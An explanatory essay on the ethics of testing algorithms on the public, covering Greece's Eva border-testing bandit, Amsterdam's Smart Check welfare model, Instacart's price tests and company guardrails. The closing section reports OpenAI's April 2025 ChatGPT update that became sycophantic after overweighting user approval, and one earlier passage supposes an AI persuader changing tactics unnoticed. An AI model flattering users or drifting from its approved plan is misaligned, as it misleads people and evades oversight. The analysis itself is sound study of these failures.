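Both studies seem weaker on debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what was done to them and correcting any false impressions. Neither the main text of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper nor Velez and colleagues' ethics statement mentions it. Debriefing would have been valuable in both. In the first study, some of the AI models made far more inaccurate claims than the human persuaders did, and participants could barely tell which claims were wrong.

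In a pilot for the second study, the chatbot gave some users a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health. It had instructions to stop if anyone seemed distressed. Eight weeks later, these users were still slightly less likely than those who had heard a balanced account to believe that scientists consider social media harmful. A short message could have told them that the chatbot had deliberately left out one side.

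### What ethics boards can catch

Ethics boards have a mixed record with online experiments. Cornell's board decided that it had no role in the Facebook study. Zurich's committee gave sound advice but didn't make sure that anyone followed it. Boards at Yale and Columbia found the chatbot study exempt, which under US rules means that it didn't need full review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Many of the Reddit studies probably only analysed public posts, which is much less intrusive than replying to people under a false name.

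The boards in these cases reviewed plans, and the worst problems in Zurich came from departures from the plan there. Requiring fresh approval for any new kind of message would have helped only if somebody had checked the messages against the plan during the experiment. The forum's members read the comments every day and could have done this, but they didn't know there was a plan. If an AI system had switched to personalised arguments by itself because they won more deltas, the researchers might not have noticed the change.

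## Government algorithms tried on the public in Greece and Amsterdam

In the summer of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva revised its estimates every day as results came back, unlike the systems behind the Facebook and Reddit experiments, which did not change in response to the people they affected. Three years later, Amsterdam tried out Smart Check, a model that picked welfare applications for investigation. City staff trained Smart Check on past cases and retrained it after they found bias, but it did not update itself.

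### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece wanted its tourists back but could not test them all, because the machines that process accurate laboratory (PCR) tests had a waiting list of three to six months. The government first planned to test arrivals at random. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, describe the bandit algorithm that they built with the government instead. It ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020. In the peak season it handled forms from about 42,000 households a day, and Greece tested about 17% of those that arrived. The daily routine went as follows:

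1. At least 24 hours before arrival, each household filled in an online form giving its country and region of origin, age groups, genders, point of entry and destination in Greece.
2. Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country.
3. It estimated the infection rate of each type from the previous 14 days of test results.
4. At midnight it shared out the day's tests, within the limit for each port or airport, and sent every household a code that told border staff whether to test them.
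5. Laboratories returned the results 24 to 48 hours later, and Eva used them in its next estimates.

The form allowed more than 500,000 combinations of age, gender and region, far too many to estimate separately. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that Eva began with one type per country. It split off a region, such as Madrid, only if the region's results differed clearly from what the country's rate predicted. That summer, the results never justified splitting a type by age or gender.

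Only one or two travellers in a thousand tested positive, so a single case could make a rarely seen country look dangerous. Eva therefore blended each type's own results with the average for all types:

estimated rate = (S × average rate + positive tests) ÷ (S + all tests)

The number S, which Eva calculated from the data, determines how much weight the average gets. If the average rate is 0.2% and S is 300, a country with one positive among 100 tests has a raw rate of 1% but an estimate of only 0.4%. A country with 30 positives among 3,000 tests has the same raw rate but an estimate of 0.93%, because it has enough tests to outweigh the average.

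Eva ranked types by an index that combined the estimated rate with the value of learning more about that type, so that it would not miss a new outbreak among types with lower estimates. It therefore tested nearly everyone in the riskiest types and a few people in every other type. Some of the team's collaborators at first thought these exploratory tests were wasteful. The designers persuaded them with charts showing that the margin of error around a moderate estimate was so wide that the group could actually be risky.

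Because results were delayed, a standard bandit algorithm would have kept testing an uncertain type until the first results arrived, which might have wasted thousands of tests. Eva reduced its uncertainty about a type as soon as it assigned a test, on the assumption that the result would match its current estimate. The designers recalculated the plan for 1 September without this correction and found that Eva would have tested more than half of the arrivals from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per thousand, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89 per thousand. With the correction, it tested nearly all the arrivals from the second country and very few from the first.

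### Eva against random testing

Bastani and colleagues estimate that in the peak season, random testing with the same number of tests at each port would have found 54% as many infected travellers as Eva, give or take 9 points. Eva therefore found about 1.85 times as many. From October, when there were fewer tourists and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio fell to 1.36. The designers also compared Eva with policies that chose travellers by their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these policies would have in the peak season. The designers suspect that national figures were a poor guide because people who travelled to Greece that summer were probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people their countries were testing.

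Nobody ran the random policy alongside Eva, so its yield had to be estimated. The method gives each tested traveller more weight the less likely Eva was to test someone like them. Suppose 100 people arrive from a risky country, Eva tests them all, and 5 are positive. Another 1,000 arrive from a safer country, Eva tests 100 of them, and 2 are positive. Each person tested in the second group stands for ten, so that group probably contains 20 infected people, for a total of 25 among 1,100 arrivals. Eva found 7 of them with 200 tests, whereas 200 random tests would find 4 or 5 on average.

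The calculation is sound if the people Eva tested within each type resembled those it let through. It also depends on the exploratory tests, because a type with no tests would have no results to weight. But the system's designers made the comparison, which covers infections found at the border rather than infections prevented in Greece. Fair Observer's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Slow the Spread of COVID-19* (2021) reports Bastani's view that targeted testing helped to keep cases low for most of the summer. Greece went back into lockdown in November, and no comparison shows what would have happened without Eva.

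Most infected travellers probably still entered Greece undetected. Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* estimates that Eva caught about 40% of those without symptoms. The peak-season figures suggest a share closer to a third. Testing 17% of arrivals at random would catch roughly 17% of infections, and Eva caught 1.85 times as many.

### What travellers knew and what testing cost them

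The designers and the Greek government did not hide Eva. USC Marshall's *A Data-Driven Reopening* (2020), which announced the project before the full system went live, said that the form would produce a risk profile for each visitor, that Eva would use the profile to suggest whom to test, and that it would learn from the results. It did not mention that Greece would test some travellers whose estimated risk was low. A press release is also an unreliable way to inform travellers filling in the form the day before a flight.

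Kritikos (2020), in *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, asks how such a form can meet the requirements of informed consent when travellers have to complete it. The designers' chapter says that passengers could ask for their data to be deleted, but it mentions no right to refuse a test. However, the exception that MacKay and Chakrabarti allow for governments fits Eva better than most experiments, because states are responsible for controlling infection at their borders and a voluntary test would have missed any infected travellers who preferred not to know.

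The team worked with lawyers and privacy specialists to keep the form short. They left out medical history and occupation, although occupation would probably have improved the predictions. Eva had access only to grouped data or records without names. Bastani and colleagues warn that removing names is not enough to protect privacy. If only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese region of Gozo on a given day, anyone with the passenger list could work out her test result. An experimenter can often avoid this by making every group large, but Eva's designers could not control how many people came from Gozo.

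Nearly everyone from a high-risk place was tested and had to isolate until the result arrived, while most other visitors entered without a test. The July announcement said that isolation would usually end within 24 hours, but the laboratories took up to 48. Kritikos also warned that people suspected of being infected could face stigma. One traveller's result could affect others from the same country. According to Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Greek officials used Eva's estimates to help decide when to require a negative test from everyone arriving from a particular country.

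This unequal treatment is easier to justify than many kinds of profiling because it was based on recent, measured infection rates. Testing more people from Madrid would produce more positive results but would not, by itself, raise the proportion that were positive. The estimates also expired after two weeks, so a high rate did not count against a country for long.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

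Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while rejecting a larger share of those it did investigate. It also wanted to avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025), by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave them code, documents and results, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back totals. The tests did not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier figures.

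Smart Check scored each application on 15 pieces of information and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a score. They excluded gender and ethnicity, though they knew that other information could stand in for them. A flag led to an investigation rather than a rejection, and the investigator could demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

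Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients, who "sharply criticized the project", according to Lighthouse Reports, but the city went ahead with the pilot. The council was the closest thing the city had to a representative of the people in the pilot, so its objection should have carried more weight than ordinary design feedback. The city could legitimately overrule the council, since elected governments often have to act against the wishes of those affected, but it then owed welfare recipients an explanation.

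Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The test showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

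"Wrongly flagged" can have several meanings, and the choice between them affects who appears to be the victim. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
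| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model favours Dutch applicants on the first three measures and non-Dutch applicants on the last. The measures conflict because about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ in this way, making a model fairer by one measure will generally make it less fair by another. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the harm of unnecessary investigations evenly. The choice is defensible, but it relies on labels that the city admitted were partly subjective.

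To reduce the bias, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. On the rehearsal data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the engineers had not tried to correct, grew.

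### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new application. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and the investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

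The model probably caused extra investigations because its training data contained a far higher share of problem cases than the real population. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. It is harder to say why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's results as rates rather than numbers of applications, so it is unclear how much of the reversal was due to chance.

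How reliably a pilot measures bias depends heavily on the number of people in it. If an unbiased model wrongly flags 10% of both men and women, a pilot with 500 of each has roughly a 30% chance of wrongly flagging one sex at least 22% more often than the other. With 5,000 of each, the chance is about one in a thousand.

Smart Check also completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing from the same three months to compare it with. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to them, it could have told whether the model was worse than the caseworkers or the applications had changed. It would also have exposed half as many people to an unproven tool.

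### Learning only from the people one checks

Both governments learned outcomes only for the people they chose to check, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose the north and south of a city each produce 1,000 welfare applications, and 50 in each contain a serious mistake. Investigators check 400 random applications from the north and 40 from the south, and find 20 mistakes in the north and 2 in the south. A model that learns from the number of mistakes found will treat the north as ten times as risky, although the rate is 5% in both. If the model then directs all checks to the north, it will get no new data from the south to correct the error.

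Using rates solves the problem only when the people checked are typical of their group. If investigators check southern applications only when something seems badly wrong, those 40 will contain far more mistakes than the rest, and the south will look worse than it is. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on past investigations, which caseworkers had opened because they suspected something was wrong. The model could therefore learn their prejudices, and it had little data on the ordinary applications they had approved without investigating.

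Eva dealt with selective labels by testing a few people of every type. Smart Check had no equivalent, and adding one would have been hard to justify. An exploratory test meant a swab and about a day of isolation for a traveller, but an exploratory welfare investigation could mean an official going through the bank statements and home of someone nobody suspected. Without exploratory investigations, online learning would have made the problem worse, because retraining would have used only the people the model had flagged and provided no data about the rest.

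Amsterdam's rehearsal suggests that experts could explore more gently by reviewing a random sample of unflagged applications on paper, with no consequences for the applicants. They would miss anything that only a home visit could reveal, but they would give the model some information about people it had cleared.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Smart Check did more harm than Eva to the people it wrongly singled out. Lighthouse Reports notes that its own and others' earlier reporting had found welfare investigations to be stressful and even traumatic, while a healthy traveller tested by Eva lost some time. Eva's worse mistakes were letting in infected travellers, and the people they infected had no part in the system.

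Tourists who disliked the form could holiday elsewhere, though people travelling for work or to see a sick relative had less choice. People who needed welfare could not realistically avoid Smart Check, because the city used it on every application.

Greece also found out much sooner whether its predictions were right. Laboratory results came within two days and did not depend on why a traveller had been chosen. Amsterdam relied on investigators' judgement, and an investigator may be more inclined to find fault with an application that has been flagged. Even if every judgement is right, detecting bias requires adding up many cases by group. Amsterdam announced its decision about three months after the pilot period ended. Self-updating was safer in Greece partly because mistakes about a group could be corrected within days.

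### Whether a new public tool is an experiment

Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that testing unproven technology on the public should carry the same ethical duties as academic research. Those duties now depend largely on who runs and funds the trial. A university testing a crowd-control system usually needs ethical approval, while a police force testing the same system may not. Mollen points out that this lets partners avoid scrutiny by leaving the risky part to whichever of them has fewer obligations. Something similar happened when Cornell's ethics board left the news feed experiment to Facebook.

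The argument is especially strong for policing, where people can't decline to take part and the tools are often aimed at poor neighbourhoods. In 2011 Time magazine listed the predictive policing programme in Santa Cruz, California, among the year's best inventions. In 2020 Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban the technology. Mollen notes that Amnesty International called on the Dutch government the same year to end police experiments that predicted who would offend or where. If police treated such a tool as an experiment on human subjects, they would have to say beforehand what it should achieve, measure whether it did, and limit the harm to people it wrongly brought under suspicion.

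One reply is that all policy is tried on the public. Nobody knows exactly what a new tax or speed limit will do, and a government that needed an ethics board's approval for every change would get little done. Scholars disagree about whether research deserves stricter rules than similar activities such as policy-making. The reply is persuasive for laws that a parliament has debated and can repeal, but less so for software that a department adopts quietly and adjusts as it goes, because voters may never learn about the policy.

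It also matters whether governments check the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said that it had never audited its own model for bias. Both also tried their tools on the public, but without measurements that could have given them reason to stop. Amsterdam's failure is well known because the city tested for bias, kept the results and released them. Requiring every agency to do the same would be more practical than sending each new tool to a medical-style ethics board, though a board is worth the delay when a wrong decision could deprive someone of their income, home or liberty.

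### Deciding in advance when to stop

Amsterdam came closer than Greece to setting conditions for ending its pilot. It set written goals for judging the results and stated in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. But it did not say how much bias or how many needless investigations it would accept. The city deserves credit for stopping anyway after years of work, since another city with the same results might have adjusted the threshold and carried on.

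Eva stopped when the tourist season ended and Greece returned to lockdown. Bastani and colleagues describe no result that would have ended it earlier. Random testing, which needed no predictions, was an obvious fallback, and the designers could have compared Eva with it every week instead of at the end of the summer. Officials could then have switched if Eva had performed worse than random testing for two or three weeks in a row.

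A useful stopping condition for a welfare tool would name the measure, the limit, the minimum number of cases before the limit applies, and the person who must act. For example, Amsterdam could have agreed to let caseworkers choose whom to investigate again if, after a set number of investigations, the model was flagging more people than caseworkers did without finding problems in a larger share of them. This rule doesn't require breaking down results by group, so it can work with fewer cases than a test for bias. Checking it every few weeks might have spared some of the people whom Smart Check needlessly sent to investigators that summer.

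## Instacart's price tests and companies' internal checks

Amsterdam listed its welfare model in a public register. Instacart, an American service that sells groceries from other companies' stores for delivery or collection, gave shoppers no such notice when its software showed them different prices for the same food. In 2022 it had bought Eversight, whose software tests prices on shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) quotes later marketing in which Instacart told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1% to 3%, and their extra profit from each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Instacart also told them that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment", and called the price changes "negligible".

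### An audit by volunteer shoppers

A single shopper can't detect a price test, because they see only one price. Comparing receipts doesn't help much, since a price may change between visits. The economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union therefore worked together to have people shop for the same things at the same moment.

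In September 2025 they ran five tests, at three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, entered the same store's address, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts and sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. In the fifth, the volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., so that their location could not explain any differences, and the results were much the same.

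Many of the 437 participants sent incomplete screenshots or chose the wrong product, so the researchers analysed 193 submissions. They found more than one price for 74% of items, with the highest price for those items on average 13% above the lowest and the largest gap 23%. Basket totals differed by about 7% on average. At a Seattle Safeway, the same groceries came to $114.34 for some volunteers and $123.93 for others. Shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices throughout the basket. Some groups saw higher prices for most items, so the differences did not cancel out in the total.

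The screenshots are strong evidence that prices differed, but weaker evidence about who got which price. The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or, where they had asked about it, past use of Instacart. Random assignment would produce the same result, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest pattern.

Audits like this one are best at detecting tests that cover many people. The researchers had about 39 usable submissions per store. If Instacart had been testing prices on only 1% of a store's shoppers, the chance that those 39 included even one affected shopper would have been about one in three. Prices are also easy to compare because each is a single number. A chat assistant may give two people different answers to the same question even when there is no experiment, so volunteers would need many more comparisons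 to detect a test of one.

### The company's reply and the $1,200 estimate

Instacart replied that these were short-term A/B tests, which randomly showed some shoppers slightly higher prices than usual and others slightly lower ones. It said the prices did not respond to demand, and that neither it nor its retailers used personal data to set them. By this account, Eversight was a fixed system under test, and retailers decided afterwards what to charge. Instacart did not explain how much of that decision the software made.

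Instacart also said that retailers control their own prices, but Target was an exception. Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart, and Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge. In the Target tests, Instacart varied the size of that charge.

The most disputed figure was the investigators' estimate that a household of four could pay about $1,200 more a year. They took Instacart's estimate of what such a household spends on groceries, $17,424, and multiplied it by 7%. The result is the yearly gap between a household that always gets high prices and one that always gets low prices, if both buy all their groceries through Instacart. If the usual price lay halfway between the two, the household that always got high prices would pay about $600 more than it would without the tests. A household that moved between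 groups would pay less than that. Instacart was therefore right that $1,200 was not a typical cost, but it gave no figure of its own in its reply, although it had the sales records.

The audit also can't show how many people paid more than the usual price. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of volunteers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. Instacart says most customers see the standard price. If $4.89 was the standard price, the test gave everyone else a discount. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of volunteers got one of the two lowest totals and 13% got a total about $6 higher, so that test seems to have made a minority pay more.

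Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It promised that two families shopping for the same items, at the same time and from the same store, would see the same prices. It kept promotions, including those funded by food brands, which may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. The two families may therefore still pay different amounts.

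### Regulators and new state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had already demanded information about Eversight, as Vimal (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of the tests, according to Insurance Journal's *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (2026). She suspected that Instacart had broken a state law that requires companies to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Instacart said it believed it was in full compliance, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing*.

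In March, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Instacart and four travel companies, and in August a Senate subcommittee held a hearing (House Oversight Committee letter, 2026). In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

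Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) describes three state laws passed in 2026:

| State | Who must comply | What the law forbids, with exceptions | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large food stores and delivery services | Using personal data to charge a customer more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | Setting customised prices from personal data | February 2027 |
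| New Jersey | Anyone selling groceries | Using an algorithm and personal data to vary grocery prices | August 2027 |

New York's legislature passed its own ban in June (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*). On 19 November, business groups were still urging the governor to veto it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). New York City's council had approved a ban of its own a week earlier (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*).

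All three state laws in the table apply only when a company uses personal data, so a company that chooses shoppers at random seems to fall outside them. A court might disagree if the company used account numbers to keep each shopper in the same group. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) has a similar gap. It says that online shoppers reasonably expect the price "that anyone else browsing to that listing would see", and a random test defeats that expectation just as a personalised price does. But the proposal would require companies to disclose only personalisation. Its examples all involve a seller exploiting something it knows about a customer, such as a grocery chain charging a home with several children more for milk.

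The economist Brian Albrecht defends the distinction in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, arguing that A/B tests and prices based on personal profiles have different effects and call for different policies, if any. A random test can't single out the parents who most need milk, so it is less troubling than the FTC's example, though it may still be unfair to the people who pay more.

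### What can be wrong with a random price

In a price test, the lower price is clearly better for the shopper. The seller is uncertain only about which price is better for the seller, so equipoise can't justify assigning prices at random. The Kenyan trial of mosquito-net prices was easier to justify, because experts disagreed about which price would help the women more, and any government or charity could use the answer.

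Instacart said its tests helped retailers learn where to lower prices for everyone. That can happen if a lower price brings in enough extra sales. But the retailer decides whether to lower prices, and Instacart had advertised the software as a way to increase profit. Shoppers in the higher-priced groups paid more in tests that gave the seller information it might use to raise their prices further.

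For most shoppers the sums were small, and if the increases and reductions balanced, the average shopper lost nothing. The A/B illusion may also explain some of the anger, since shoppers would probably have accepted either price if the store had charged it to everyone. But raising a price for only a few shoppers lets a store find out, at their expense, how much people will tolerate, with much less risk of losing many customers at once than if it raised the price for everyone.

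Shoppers also had no chance to refuse. Those who objected could have used another store only if they had known about the test. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,240 American adults, which James describes, 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge users different prices for any reason. Instacart could not reasonably assume that its customers would have agreed to the test.

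Retailers can learn about prices in fairer ways. They can test only discounts, so that nobody pays more than usual, but then they won't learn what would happen if they raised a price. They can randomize prices by store, so that everyone in a store pays the same, but the results will be less precise. They can also refund the difference after each purchase to shoppers who paid more, but this works only until shoppers come to expect the refund.

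### When an algorithm acts on the results

Suppose a jar of peanut butter costs a store $3. At a price of $4, 60 of every 100 shoppers buy it, and the store makes a $60 profit. At $4.80, only 50 buy it, but the profit rises to $90. A bandit algorithm rewarded for profit will move everyone to $4.80. The 50 who still buy the jar pay $40 more in total, and ten who would have bought it at $4 don't buy it.

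In this example, the algorithm sends more shoppers to the arm that is worse for them, using the same kind of rule that sent more babies in the newborn trials to the treatment that seemed to be saving lives. Regret here is the store's lost profit, so giving a shopper the $4 price adds to it. The algorithm would lower prices only if that earned the store more profit.

Random tests can also lead to personalised prices. If the store checks who bought the jar at each price, it may find that parents hardly react to the increase while students stop buying. It can then charge parents $4.80 and students $4. The experiment assigned prices without using personal data, but the resulting pricing rule uses it. If a disclosure rule applies only at this second stage, shoppers find out after the company has learned how to charge them more.

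### Guardrail metrics

Companies have ways to catch bad experiments. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarises Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara's account of how the company uses guardrail metrics to stop one team from improving its results at another's expense. Airbnb sends an experiment for review if an important measure falls by more than a set threshold. It also requires each test to run until the standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the result, is below a set fraction of that threshold, such as 80%. Any statistically significant fall in an especially sensitive measure, such as revenue, leads to a review, however small the fall.

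Suppose the threshold is a fall of 1% and the standard error is 0.8%. The first rule will flag about 89% of changes that truly cause a 2% fall, but only half of those that cause a 1% fall. It will also flag about 11% of changes that do nothing. Halving the standard error would make the rule more reliable, but would require exposing about four times as many users to the experiment.

Airbnb can also allow a higher threshold when a test covers a smaller share of users, so that small tests don't take much longer than large ones. This makes sense for protecting the company's totals, but people in a small test may fare worse, on average, than Airbnb would tolerate in a large one.

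The guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month. After review, Airbnb stopped about five of them and let the rest go ahead. Some of the rest were probably false alarms. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes one change the guardrails caught, in which a team stopped showing a property's house rules at checkout. This increased bookings but lowered review ratings. The guardrails affect decisions, but the review is internal, and the figures can't show how many harmful changes the guardrails missed.

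Spotify reports a rollback rate of 42% and treats it as a sign that its experiments are working well. But it also sells testing software, so it has a reason to publicise the figure, and a high rate could reflect poor ideas as well as good checks. Its advice to choose guardrail metrics before a test is sound, because people who have seen the results can explain away any fall. Spotify also points out that the main danger with a guardrail is missing a real harm, and that each additional guardrail requires a larger test.

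### Staged exposure, automatic shutdown and holdouts

A company can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 5%, then half. This protects well against common, immediate harms but does little against rare ones. Suppose a company has a million users, and one in 1,000 normally complains each week. A new version doubles that rate. At the 1% stage, the company would expect about 20 complaints instead of 10, which could easily be chance. At 5%, it would expect 100 instead of 50, which is hard to miss. But if the harm normally affects one user in 100,000, even a release to half of all users would produce only about 10 cases instead of 5.

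Automatic shutdown makes the early stages safer. Software compares incoming results with preset limits and turns the new version off if it crosses one, without waiting for an engineer. This requires quick data. In *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe a system that gives nearly immediate results for the first 24 hours of an experiment, which is long enough to catch major problems. After that, experimenters rely on slower, more comprehensive figures. The early limits have to be wide because checking every hour creates many chances to shut down a harmless version over random variation.

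Shutdown also depends on accurate records. Microsoft says every product team on its testing platform asks for trustworthy results. If a new version crashes before it can log the crash, it may look safer than the old one, and the software will then leave it running.

Some harms take months to appear. A company can detect them by keeping a few randomly chosen users on the old version after a launch, a group called a long-term holdout. Suppose a new pricing method raises profit per customer by 3%, but after a year only 70 of every 100 customers remain, compared with 75 in the holdout. The company is then making about 4% less profit than it would have with the old method, although the original test looked like a success.

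One drawback of a holdout is that its members also go without any real improvements. Another is that it can miss damage to a company's reputation. If Instacart had kept some customers on uniform prices, those customers would have seen the same headlines as the others in December 2025. Both groups might then have lost trust, and comparing them would have shown little difference.

### When the harm is not a metric

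All of these checks depend on what someone has decided to measure. In a price test, the shopper's loss appears in the company's data as higher revenue, so a guardrail on revenue would not flag it. The audit found a subtler case at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., where every volunteer saw a bottle of ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A larger apparent discount might sell more ketchup, and a guardrail on the price paid would not flag it, so someone has to check whether the original price was genuine.

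A company could turn some of these concerns into metrics. It could limit how much any customer pays above the usual price during a test, and ask a sample of customers beforehand whether they would object. But it can't list every harm in advance, and a launch can pass its A/B test and still go wrong, as a ChatGPT update did in 2025.

In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Andrea Polonioli and colleagues (2023) propose broader ethical principles for A/B tests and a list of questions for the people who run them. They call their approach "soft" ethics, meaning that companies should do more than the law requires. They doubt that any single measure will make companies follow the principles, and discuss a mixture of education, governance and incentives. Their questions could help where metrics can't, because answering them requires a team to think about who might be harmed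 before it has any data.

A company can answer the questions in its own favour. Instacart told the investigators that it was "always transparent about pricing", even though it said in its marketing that shoppers didn't know about the experiments. The questions would be a stronger check if someone outside the team had to approve the answers and could refuse. Companies could also publish a list of finished price tests, with the prices in each arm, the number of shoppers and the effect on what they paid. Volunteers could then compare the list with their own screenshots.

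## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Instacart's shoppers would probably have objected to its price tests if they had known about them, but when OpenAI tested a new version of ChatGPT on some of its users in April 2025, they liked it. OpenAI released it to everyone, then began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

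OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in batches rather than having it update itself from its conversations. The company had released five major updates in the year since the model's launch.

### How approval became a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains these updates. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of good answers. They then have it answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

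The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users may also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from clicks scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer comes out ahead, 0.70 to 0.60, even though the main signal still scores the frank one higher.

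OpenAI did not disclose the actual weights, and it did not blame the clicks alone. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked, which fits the company's own explanation. But OpenAI called that explanation an early assessment, and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

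### What the checks showed

Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. These "offline" tests used fixed sets of questions rather than live users. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, though they also included questions about topics such as suicide and health.

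OpenAI then A/B tested the remaining candidates on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new version before launch, in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought HH felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH did too much to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

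The testers had no measurements to weigh against the A/B test results. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and later admitted that the decision was "the wrong call".

Discussing OpenAI's post, the software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. That is fair in this case, but companies run A/B tests partly because experts' hunches are often wrong, and giving every uneasy tester a veto would block many good updates. OpenAI could instead have delayed the launch while it investigated. If the employees' account is right, the complaint was specific enough to check. Testers could have written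 a few hundred prompts, each containing a bad idea, given them to HH and its predecessor, and counted how often each version praised the idea.

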